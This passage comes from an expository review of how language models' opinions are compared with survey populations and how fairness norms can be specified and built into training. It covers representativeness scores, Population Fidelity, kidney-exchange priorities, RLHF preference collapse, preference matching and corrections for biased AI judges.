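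where Pₖ is the share of the population that chose one of the first k answers and Qₖ is the same share for the learner. The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions piled up at opposite ends.

Suppose the population's shares on a four-point scale are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the learner's are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The population's running totals after the first three answers are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and the learner's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The gaps between these totals are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. They add up to 0.4, and dividing by 3 gives about 0.13. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the gap in shares from the running example.

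Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, explain why the earth mover's distance suits opinion scales. On a four-point scale, moving a tenth of the answers from "agree strongly" to the neighbouring "agree" adds only 0.03 to the distance, while moving them to the far end adds 0.1. Measures such as KL divergence ignore the order of the answers, so they cannot distinguish a small shift in opinion from a reversal. The earth mover's distance does assume that the steps are equally wide, and nobody can really know whether that is true of the step from "neither" to "disagree".

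Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They compared the answers of nine language models with those of various groups of Americans on OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. Their score, which later researchers adopted widely, is 1 minus the normalised distance between a model's answers and a group's, averaged over the questions.

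*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues, 2026) applied the score to 12 Asian countries and territories, using weighted answers from Pew surveys about religion and society. The public files give the questions only in English, so the researchers paid experienced translators to put them into local languages. GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. Newer models have since replaced both.

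Scores above 90% are easier to get than they look. In the four-answer example above, a learner that picks an answer at random would score 87%, so a developer should compare any such score with what a random or constant answer would get. Shankar and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ignores the order of the answers and runs from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. A small Llama 3.2 model had a representativeness score of 95% for Taiwan, but its divergence on religious questions there stayed above 0.8 in both English and Chinese. Asking in the local language did help for Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, where switching to Sinhala cut the divergence from 0.47 to 0.32, though a third measure, the Hellinger distance, barely changed.

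### Right in total and wrong for every group

A model can match the whole population's distribution and still misdescribe every group in it. Suppose a country consists of two equal groups, and 50% of one and 10% of the other agree with the jobs statement, so that 30% agree overall. A model that gives 30% for both groups matches the total exactly but is 20 points off for each group. In Nigeria, Horowitz and Fetterolf report, 43% of adults said equal rights for women were very important, including 54% of women and 31% of men. A simulated Nigerian public at 43% for both sexes would hide the disagreement that a researcher most likely wanted to study.

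Real models often make this mistake. In a study of "machine bias" published in 2025, Boelaert and colleagues divided World Values Survey respondents into 687 cells by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, then had language models answer as members of each cell. The models' answers varied far too little. On a question about happiness, the median distance between two cells was 0.115 in the survey and 0.033 for the model Mixtral. The models also misrepresented different groups depending on the model and the topic, so there was no single favoured group to correct for.

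da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, reproduced that study and extended it to newer models. They score a model on three things:

- **Accuracy** is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers for a cell and the survey's.
- **Adaptability** compares the amount of variation between cells. It is 1 when the model's cells differ from one another as much as the survey's do, and it falls if they differ too little or too much.
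- **Structure** is the rank correlation between the model's distances and the survey's, taken over all pairs of cells. It is high when the same pairs are close together and the same pairs far apart, and negative correlations count as 0.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a model that scores 0 on one scores 0 overall, whatever its other scores. The model that answers 30% for both groups has an accuracy of 0.8 but an adaptability of 0.

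Across 164 combinations of model version, survey question and method of getting answers, median accuracy was about 0.83 and median structure about 0.06. Structure was the weakest of the three scores in 159 of them. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with that of a baseline that gives every cell the survey's average distribution. The baseline did at least as well as the models in 157 of the 164 combinations. Models that varied more between cells were hardly better, because they put the differences between the wrong cells. Of nine cases in which an unmodified model exaggerated the variation between cells, only one had a structure score above 0.1.

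Part of the shortfall must come from noise in the survey. The happiness question had 26,981 respondents in 687 cells, or about 39 people per cell, so a measured share of 30% could easily be off by 14 points. Even a perfect model of the population would therefore score below 1 on structure. But noise probably can't account for a median as low as 0.06, since Boelaert and colleagues found that an ordinary statistical model using the same demographic details predicted the cells better than the language models did.

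The structure score also fails to detect when a model reverses the order of the groups, because it measures only the distances between them. Suppose the agreement rates in three groups are 10%, 30% and 50%, and a model gives 50%, 30% and 10%. Every pair of groups is still the right distance apart, so structure and adaptability are both 1. Accuracy falls only to 0.73, and the overall score is 0.90, even though the model has swapped the most and least egalitarian groups. Anyone who uses the method should also check whether the model's estimate for each named group is too high or too low.

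### Training on national answers

An obvious remedy is to train the model on survey answers from the country in question. Da Silva and colleagues tested this with six models, training each once on German answers and once on Mexican answers. They paired World Values Survey questions, and paraphrases of them, with answers taken from national totals. The training data included none of the four test questions.

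Training towards Mexico brought the models' average answers closer to the Mexican average, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the overall fidelity score within Mexico fell by 0.010, because the models became no better at reproducing the differences between groups of Mexicans. Training towards Germany didn't improve the average, and when the models wrote out full answers, it moved their average 0.087 further from the German one. The median adaptability score fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico. These results are roughly what one should expect from data that contain a national answer to each question and no information about who disagrees with it. Some individual models did improve, so one can't conclude from the averages that the approach always fails.

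Retraining a model on the groups where its errors are largest can leave another group with the largest errors. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested three models on 63 demographic profiles from three countries and retrained them on the five profiles with the largest errors. For Bielik, a Polish model, all five improved and the overall error fell by 16.8%. But the group with the largest errors changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people. A developer who measured only the five targeted profiles would have seen them all improve and missed the errors on elderly Chinese people.

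### Emulated voters and the demand for equal accuracy

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested the same problem on votes. They gave language models the profiles of real respondents to American election surveys, had the models predict each person's choice for president, and compared the predictions with the votes people reported. For the 2020 election, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 85% of individual votes correctly, and its overall Democratic share was only 3.1 points off. But its Democratic share was 10.6 points too low among men and 13.5 points too high among Native Americans, although the latter group had only 89 members. The simulated gap between men and women was about three times its real size.

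Running the model several times and taking the majority answer made no real difference, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Changing the information in the profile did make a difference. Leaving out gender cut Claude's largest error for a gender group by 42%, and leaving out education cut its largest error for an education group by 64%. But when race was left out, Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from within a point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. A rule against giving models protected characteristics may make sense for hiring, but here it would have reduced the error for gender and increased it for race.

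Instructing the models to be fair also increased error. When Qi and colleagues told them to avoid under-representing the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community, Claude's error for Native Americans in 2020 grew from 12.4 points to 25.8. Qi and colleagues note that fairness methods built for hiring aim to treat different groups similarly, whereas an emulated electorate has to preserve real differences between them. In the two-group example above, making the predictions equal produces 30% for both groups.

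Qi and colleagues judge fairness by the largest error for any group. This is a sensible measure, but it adds a norm to a task that is supposed to be purely descriptive. Suppose one group makes up 90% of a country and another makes up 10%. One model is off by 1 point for the large group and 10 points for the small one, an average error of 1.9 points per person. Another is off by 3 points for both. The first is more accurate on average, so someone who prefers the second must either believe the small group is owed an equally good description or need figures for that group in particular. Population Fidelity involves a similar choice, since it counts every cell equally regardless of how many people are in it.

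Equal accuracy is a much weaker norm than equal treatment of men and women. It requires a learner to describe every group's opinions with equal accuracy, whatever those opinions are, so a learner that met it perfectly would still report that nine in ten Egyptian respondents gave men priority over women.

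## Stating a normative standard precisely enough to use

"Be fair to men and women" is too vague to train or test a learner against, so someone has to turn it into a number, a range or a rule. The running example used a number, requiring the learner to agree with the jobs statement in 0% of its answers. A range might require the learner to recommend the woman in 48% to 52% of cases when managers describe a man and a woman who are equally qualified. A rule might be that changing only an applicant's sex must never change the advice.

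A learner can pass one of these tests and fail another. It could reject the jobs statement every time and still favour male applicants when a manager asks for advice. It could also recommend women in exactly half of all cases by preferring men as engineers and women as nurses, which would satisfy the range but break the rule. If a developer writes only "equal treatment" in the specification, whoever writes the test has to decide which standard it means.

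### Equal treatment and its defaults

Equal treatment is the easiest ideal to turn into a test, and anyone who can query the model can challenge the result by showing that changing one detail of a prompt changes the answer. But developers must still decide which differences between people are relevant, and some questions require treating groups differently. Developers also often shift from treating like cases alike to giving every group an equal share, which is a more demanding norm.

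Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silenced Biases*, use equal shares as their ideal. Their prompts name a role, such as "a strong job candidate", list ten groups and ask which is most likely to fit. A perfectly fair model would choose each group 10% of the time. When a small Llama model named a nationality for the job candidate, it chose "American" in about 91% of answers, 810% more often than the ideal. Hardly anyone would call that fair, so the choice of baseline makes little difference here.

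It matters more when the gaps are small, because the ideal depends on how somebody drew up the list. One of the ten nationalities is British. If the list had English, Scottish and Welsh instead, it would have twelve entries, and the ideal share for people from Britain would rise from 10% to 25% without anyone changing their mind about fairness. Some roles are also insulting. For "a healthcare scammer", the ideal model names each nationality equally often, though most people would probably say a fair model names none of them. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that later work could use baselines that depend on the context.

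A norm of equal shares must also specify what should be shared equally. Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025), in *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, asked five Llama-based models to suggest jobs for a recently laid-off friend, varying the friend's pronouns and country of origin, and measured how far the suggestions were from a uniform distribution. Latxa, a model with extra training in Basque, spread its suggestions fairly evenly over types of work, but some types included hardly any women. Llama 3 Instruct favoured certain types of work but kept the same gender ratio in all of them. Latxa is fairer if the norm is an even spread over occupations, but Llama 3 Instruct is fairer if the norm is that gender should make no difference. The second norm is much easier to defend, because suggesting teaching more often than architecture wrongs nobody.

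Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues concede most of this. They write that a society may not need as many architects as teachers, that occupations need not be distributed the same way in every country, and that the best response might be to ask about the friend's qualifications. They call uniformity a starting point, and it is a reasonable one for a first measurement. But a developer who trains a model towards uniformity adopts it as a norm and needs to defend it.

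### Explicit principles

A developer can instead adopt a principle that somebody has already written down. Statutes, procurement rules and ethics commissions sometimes supply one. In 2017, a commission appointed by the German government published rules for automated driving. One rule is that when an accident is unavoidable, the car's software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

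A year later, Awad and colleagues published *The Moral Machine experiment*, based on a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not save everyone. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. A value learner trained to match these decisions would learn to weigh age, which the German rule forbids.

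The survey is weaker evidence against the rule than its size suggests. Respondents were self-selected and disproportionately young, educated men, and the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mostly East Asian and Muslim-majority countries. Respondents also had to choose between victims and were never asked whether manufacturers should be allowed to build age into the choice. A person could spare the child on the screen and still not want cars to estimate pedestrians' ages.

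The German rule is easy to apply because an engineer can remove age from the software's inputs. Anyone can also read the rule and object to it. The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. This is harder to apply because an engineer has to work out where general programming ends and offsetting begins. Broader principles are even harder to apply. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) point out that ethicists support many rival theories, that it is hard to justify insisting on one of them, and that a rule such as "minimize harm" is too vague to program safely.

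### Removing some preferences before adding up the rest

A developer who doesn't want to pick a principle can start from people's own judgments and correct them for ignorance and prejudice. Two arguments from the 1970s set out how this might work.

John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, thought morality should add up everyone's preferences, with two corrections. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he counted only the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person does not require helping them hurt another.

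In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what a person gets themselves, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Counting their preference gives the swimmers extra weight, which Dworkin called double counting. Counting contempt gives less weight to the people whom others despise. Utilitarians promise to count everyone equally, but if they count external preferences, what a person receives depends partly on how much others respect them.

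The two filters give different results for the jobs statement. Suppose 300 of 1,000 adults agree with it, 100 of them out of hostility towards women. Harsanyi's exclusion removes those 100 answers, leaving 200 of 900 in agreement, or 22%. Suppose another 100 agree only because they wrongly believe that few women support a family. Correcting that belief would change their minds and reduce agreement to 100 of 900, or 11%. The remaining 100 are neither hostile nor misinformed, so applying both filters brings the target closer to equal treatment but does not reach it.

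Dworkin's filter removes nearly all the answers, including most of the 700 that favour equal treatment, because the statement is about how jobs should be shared among other people. Only each person's own wish for work remains, and the developer would count a woman's wish the same as a man's. This leads to equal treatment whatever the majority thinks. A serious drawback is that the filter also discards generous preferences, such as a childless voter's wish for better schools.

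Both corrections produce a filtered dataset, which outsiders can contest only if the developer publishes what was removed and why. Harsanyi's version has the more serious practical problem, because surveys and preference data rarely record motives. The developer has to guess them, and may be tempted to classify any view they dislike as malicious or ignorant.

### Deliberation

Deliberation lets people correct their own judgments. A group hears evidence, argues, and agrees on a recommendation. Only its members can contest the wording before they adopt it, and others have to object afterwards. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, expects shared principles to come from a process in which equal citizens adjust their principles and judgments until the two are consistent, but he doesn't specify the form of that process.

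People may revise their moral judgments when they have to explain them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney, and four changed their opinions during the conversation. But the interviews were private, so they can't show what a group would have agreed on. A group can also settle only a few questions, and its compromises may be vague. If a panel decides that age should count "a little", a programmer still has to choose the weight.

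### Who gets the kidney

Kidney exchange shows how several of these sources combine in practice. It serves patients who have a willing donor whose kidney they cannot use. If Ann's donor suits Bob and Bob's donor suits Ann, the two pairs swap. Several sets of swaps may save the same number of people, and software must choose between them. Committees have usually set the priorities by hand. Freedman and colleagues learned them from surveys instead. They did this as a demonstration and did not recommend it for real use.

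They first asked 100 online workers to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy "morally ought" to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was acceptable to 80 workers and unacceptable to 10. Health-related behaviour such as drinking had 53 mentions for and 5 against, general health had 44 for and 9 against, and having dependents had 18 for and 5 against. Most respondents did not accept race as a factor, so the researchers left it out of the patient descriptions.

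The selection of attributes depended on the researchers' choices as well as the survey answers. The researchers had mentioned age as an example in the instructions, which probably raised its count. They also kept only the top three attributes, because mentions dropped sharply after the third. This cutoff excluded dependents, which had more than three times as many supporters as opponents.

Next, 289 other people compared eight fictional patients, two at a time, in all 28 possible pairs. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient *i* a score pᵢ such that

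P(i is chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 1.000 |
| Aged 30, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.103 |
| Aged 70, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 0.070 |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| Aged 70, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
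| Aged 70, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.011 |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The top two scores imply that people choose the first patient over the second 1/1.236, or 81%, of the time, not that saving the first is four times as important. The survey also had no question about whether two high-scoring patients should come before three low-scoring ones, so Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that achieve it.

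In simulations, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance without the scores, but with them the top type found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, barely changed the results, so the precise numbers learned from 8,092 comparisons mattered very little. The ranking mattered, and so did two decisions that could not have come from the comparisons: the choice of which attributes to show people, and the rule that priorities should never reduce the number of transplants.

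The German commission would presumably have objected to the first of these decisions, since it prohibits the use of age. An exchange could meet part of that objection by replacing age with the years of life a patient is likely to gain, which is closer to the medical reason for considering age. Leaving out race doesn't guarantee racial fairness, because some illnesses and habits are more common in some racial groups than others. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden bias could remain.

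Dworkin's filter would exclude almost every answer in the survey as an external preference, because nearly everyone who took it was saying what strangers should get. That test seems too strict to me for a question where the only personal preference is each patient's wish to live, but it does explain why a 70-year-old might resent being ranked by a crowd.

Later studies cast doubt on how firmly people hold such judgments. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, the 52 participants almost always answered easy cases the same way, but on three controversial ones they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five participants were consistent throughout. Inconsistent answers took longer on average, so haste doesn't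 seem to be the cause. They were most common when a participant's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. A developer could therefore treat patients whose scores fall within a certain range of each other as tied and draw lots, instead of relying on a falsely precise number.

People's reasoning is also more complicated than a list of weights. Half of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or other non-linear rules, such as counting a feature only beyond a certain point, and six of the 20 were unsure of some of their decisions. Adding a fixed number of points for each drink or year of age cannot reproduce this reasoning.

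A single set of scores hides disagreement between people as well. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) estimates how the weights vary across the population and draws a new set each time a patient and donor join the exchange. In simulations, this satisfied the sampled preferences better without reducing the number of transplants. But it represents disagreement about whether drinking should count and doesn't resolve it, so a patient who misses out on a kidney because of an unlucky draw may still ask whether drinking should have counted at all.

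A kidney exchange that skipped these decisions and relied on a language model would still be applying a norm, but one that nobody had chosen. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave kidney dilemmas to models from 2024 and 2025. People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, and the models in only 0.2% to 6%. Some models also preferred patients with fewer dependents, contrary to most people.

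### Does calling a system biased impose a contested view?

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, argue that people make accusations of bias too freely. They imagine a bank whose algorithm refuses loans to members of an ethnic minority more often than to other applicants. The difference disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on these measures because of discrimination elsewhere. Under many definitions, the algorithm would be biased because it adds to an unjust inequality.

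Muralidharan and colleagues argue that in policy and activism, calling a system biased amounts to demanding that someone change it. Pressing a demand that people could reasonably reject is authoritarian, they argue, because it treats them as people one may push around. The usual definitions of bias assume that inequality is bad in itself and that contributing to structural injustice is always wrong, and reasonable people reject both assumptions. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that critics should call a system biased only when every reasonable theory of justice would condemn its use.

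They apply this to screening for a serious eye disease that human graders detect in 90% of the patients who have it. If an algorithm detected 97% of cases in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else, they would not call it biased, because both groups would do better than before and the difference is not unjust under some reasonable theories. They would call it biased if it detected only 89% of cases in the first group, because those patients would then receive worse care than the existing standard, which even a libertarian could condemn as a kind of deception.

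The objection is strong against equal shares, because many reasonable people don't regard equal shares as fair. It is much weaker against equal treatment in the running example. Muralidharan and colleagues themselves hold that an algorithm is biased if it rejects black applicants and accepts equally qualified white ones. Preferring a man to an equally qualified woman is the same kind of discrimination. They also exempt a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to release. A developer may therefore hold its own product to a stricter norm than it could demand of others.

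Binns's earlier work suggests a reply to the rest of the objection. Anyone who deploys an algorithm already relies on moral assumptions, such as that it is fair to judge a loan applicant by how other people have behaved. Leaving the bank's algorithm alone therefore also imposes a contested view on the applicants it rejects. Binns wants decision-makers to justify their systems by principles that all reasonable people could accept, and he mentions equality of opportunity as a possible one. This puts the burden of justification on the bank, whereas Muralidharan and colleagues put it on the critic and let the least demanding reasonable theory prevail when theories disagree. Binns's view is more convincing for decisions like loans, because the bank has the power and the applicant has to live with the result. It means the bank cannot simply presume that its existing system is fair, though it does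 not prove the egalitarian right.

### Can the public's own ideals supply the norm?

A developer could avoid some of this dispute by asking people which principles an AI should follow. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers to such a question from the PRISM dataset, written by people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Only 12% asked for fairness or equality, but nobody asked for the opposite. The answers averaged about 40 words and recorded what came to mind first, so the other 88% may well care about equality too. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, so they don't represent the world's population.

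Another 18% objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. Some complained of a "white male eurocentric" viewpoint and others of a "woke/liberal" one, so debiasing that satisfied one group would look like more bias to the other. Truthfulness also meant different things to different people, from citing experts to stating unpopular views. Like Kazeev and Phan's floor, truthfulness cannot determine whether a learner should agree with the jobs statement.

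People's ideals can still be a useful check on their particular judgments. Freedman and colleagues observe that people often show racial and gender biases that they reject and would not want an AI to copy. In the Pew survey, many people who called equal rights for women important also said men should have priority when jobs are scarce. A developer who trains an AI towards equal treatment can cite the first answer in support.

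That appeal involves some interpretation, because many respondents evidently saw no conflict between the two answers. A better survey would include a direct question about the proposed rule, such as whether an AI that advises employers should ever give different advice because an applicant is a woman. If most people said no, the developer would have public support for a rule precise enough to test.

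## Writing the standard into the training objective

The developer in the running example now has two numbers, the 30% that a survey measured and the 0% that equal treatment requires. Neither appears in ordinary RLHF, which maximises a reward learned from people's comparisons. If the developer runs RLHF unchanged, the learner's rate of agreement will depend on settings that nobody chose with either standard in mind.

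### From comparisons to answers

RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that scored the kidney patients. Each answer y has a reward r(y), and exp(r(y)) takes the place of a patient's score:

P(y₁ is preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If raters always pick the reply they agree with, 30% choose the one that endorses the jobs statement and 70% choose the one that rejects it. The rejecting reply's reward is then higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A reward model that has learned this gap still contains the population's split, because putting the gap back into the formula gives 30%.

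The next stage trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually the same model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the sum over all answers of π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. It is zero when the two models give every answer equally often and grows as they move apart. Developers include this penalty because reward models are imperfect, and a language model trained only to raise its score will exploit their errors. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. (Some papers write β for its reciprocal, so a large β there means a weak penalty.)

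This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model is neutral and agrees with the jobs statement half the time. The trained learner's odds of agreeing are then (0.3/0.7) raised to the power 1/β. If β is 1, the learner agrees 30% of the time, as the population does. But Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the odds are (3/7)¹⁰, or about 1 in 4,800, and the learner agrees in only 0.02% of its answers.

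### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse", in which training almost eliminates a minority's preference. In their simplest case, which has no KL penalty, a reply preferred by 51% of raters gets a slightly higher reward than the other reply, so the model maximizes its average reward by giving the preferred reply every time.

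With a penalty, the learner's answers change less abruptly around a near-tie. At β = 0.1, 51% agreement in the population becomes 60% agreement in the learner's answers, but at β = 0.01 it becomes 98%. A survey of 1,200 people cannot reliably distinguish 49% from 51%, so at the lower setting sampling error alone could determine whether the learner almost always agrees or almost never does.

The reference model can also distort the result. Even at β = 1, the solution multiplies the population's odds by the reference model's odds, so a reference model that agrees 10% of the time brings the learner's agreement down to 4.5%. If the reference model never gives an answer, no finite reward can make the learner give it. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies to real prompts and found that the reference model's relative preference between the two was very often close to 0 or 1. They suspect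 that length is partly responsible, because a longer reply's probability is the product of more token probabilities and so is usually much lower. Choosing a different reference model is not a practical way to undo the collapse, because ending at 30% with β = 0.1 would require one that agreed with the jobs statement 99.95% of the time.

A team could easily mistake a result of 0.02% for successful normative debiasing because it is so close to the norm. But if 70% of adults agreed with the statement, the same training would produce a learner that agreed 99.98% of the time. In the World Values Survey, about 64% of Malaysian respondents who took a side agreed, and the same settings would turn that into 99.7%. Because preference collapse follows the majority, whichever side that is, a developer who wants equal treatment has to put it into the objective, even if a test of the current model shows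 almost no sexist answers.

### Matching the population's shares

Xiao and colleagues looked for a term that would make training return the shares implied by the reward model. The term they found is −log π(y), which is larger for rarer answers. The developer adds it to the reward in place of the KL penalty and maximises

sum over y of π(y) [r(y) − log π(y)]

To see why this works, let p(y) = exp(r(y))/Z be the share that the Bradley–Terry model implies for each answer, where Z is now the sum of exp(r(y)) over all answers. Then r(y) = log p(y) + log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

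log Z − KL(π ‖ p)

Training cannot change log Z. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π and p are identical, so the best possible learner gives each answer exactly as often as p does. In the running example, it agrees 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also proved the converse by solving a differential equation. Any added term with this property must equal −log π plus parts that don't affect the optimum.

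The ordinary KL penalty has two terms, −β log π and +β log π_ref. Preference matching raises the weight on the first term to 1 and drops the second. Slocum and colleagues keep both terms but weight them separately. With weights of 1 and 0.1, a reference model that agrees 10% of the time lowers the learner's rate of agreement only from 30% to about 26%.

In their experiments, however, a weight between the usual small value and 1 worked best, because text quality fell as the weight rose. They suggest that noise may be one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in their dataset, and researchers think much of that disagreement is random. Exaggerating the majority's choice removes some of this noise, which is useful when a few raters misread a question about grammar. On the jobs question, the same setting would suppress a real opinion, so a developer needs to know which kind of disagreement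 the data contain before choosing the weight.

A bonus for rare answers can also spread probability over meaningless text, which is not a problem for a question with two answers. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models that Xiao and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, and nearly all the strings that can be built from them are meaningless. The plain version of preference matching gave OPT-1.3B a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step) of 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to replies to which the reference model gave a reasonably high probability, and used the ordinary penalty for the rest.

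They measured success by the KL divergence between the language model's and the reward model's relative preferences over two replies to each prompt. The best setting reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (β = 1) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (β = 0.1). Both models were small even in 2024, so these results now matter mainly as the first evidence that the method can work on text.

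The remaining divergences were also large. For comparison, a learner that always gave a reply to which the reward model assigned 21% would score 1.57. The training also more than doubled the length of Llama-2-7B's replies and reduced their measured diversity. These tests compared the learner with the reward model, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether the reward model's shares matched the population's.

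### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, pairwise comparisons aren't enough to work out what share of the population favours each answer. Suppose half the raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. Now suppose half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. B is now the favourite of half the raters, but every comparison still splits evenly, so a developer who has only the comparisons cannot tell the two populations apart.

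Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that comparisons at least set an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite is A. That share cannot exceed the lowest percentage A receives against any other answer, because everyone whose favourite is A would choose it every time. Their method, population-proportional alignment, finds this limit for each answer and then scales the limits so that they add up to 100%. In the running example with two answers, the limits are 30% and 70%. These already add up to 100%, so the method returns the population's shares exactly. In the three-answer example, each limit is 50%, so each answer gets a third, whichever of the two populations the raters came from.

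This spreads the unavoidable error fairly evenly, but it can give a third of the answers to a view that nobody holds as a first choice. A survey that asks people for their favourite answer avoids this problem, so the developer should use one instead if it exists.

Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can both guarantee every group a share of the answers and always choose an option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. They therefore add a setting that adjusts the balance between the two aims. They tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. At the most proportional setting, people preferred the method's choice to a random film 60% of the time, and the worst-served group got 49% of its fair share. At the most majoritarian setting, people preferred the method's choice 78% of the time, but the worst-served group got none of its fair share, the same as for RLHF.

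The results for language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on questions about favourite colours, using 1,000 simulated raters and ten possible answers. The most proportional setting gave the worst-served group only 9% of its fair share. That was still an improvement on direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, which gave that group almost nothing.

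### When an AI does the rating

Developers increasingly have a language model judge pairs of replies because human raters are slow and expensive. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI judge's preferences and people's. Its method estimates this difference from a small set of comparisons that both the AI and people have labelled, then subtracts it.

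Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 comparisons on the jobs question and picks the agreeing reply in 10% of them. People label 500 similar pairs and prefer the agreeing reply in 30%, while the judge picks it in 10% of those same pairs. The judge's estimated bias is −20 points, and subtracting it from the 10% in the large set gives 30%. Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to the training loss. If the replies in the human-labelled set came from a different model, they also reweight those comparisons.

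They tested one version of the method by flipping 40% of the preference labels in several datasets and restoring the true labels for a fifth of the examples. On a task of writing positive film reviews, a model trained on the mixed labels beat the starting model 84% of the time. With the correction, it won 93% of the time, close to the 96% achieved when all the labels were true. But random flips are an easy kind of error. They push the share of labels favouring any answer towards a half, so 30% would become 46%. A real judge might instead lean the same way on every question about gender.

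A more realistic test used a weak language model as the judge and a stronger one in place of people. The two agreed on only 62% of comparisons. The correction raised the win rate from 72% to 79%, a little over half of the way to the 84% reached when all the labels came from the stronger model.

This is population debiasing with the human raters as the reference population and their preferences taken as the truth. If a company had deliberately built its AI judge to reject the jobs statement every time, the correction would treat that as a bias of −30 points and remove it. Xia and colleagues leave the question of how their method interacts with normative constraints to future work. Until someone studies it, a developer who uses both should leave the questions the norm covers out of the correction, or apply the norm afterwards.

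### Caps, penalties and filters

A developer can write a norm into training as a cap on the learner's answers, a penalty on the reward or a filter on the data. The same norm can produce quite different learners depending on which method the developer uses.

A cap limits how often the learner may agree. Suppose the developer allows up to 5% agreement, to leave room for replies that a grader misreads. Preference matching alone would give 30%, and any move below that takes the learner further from the population, so training reduces agreement only to the 5% cap. In a country where only 3% of adults agree, the cap would change nothing.

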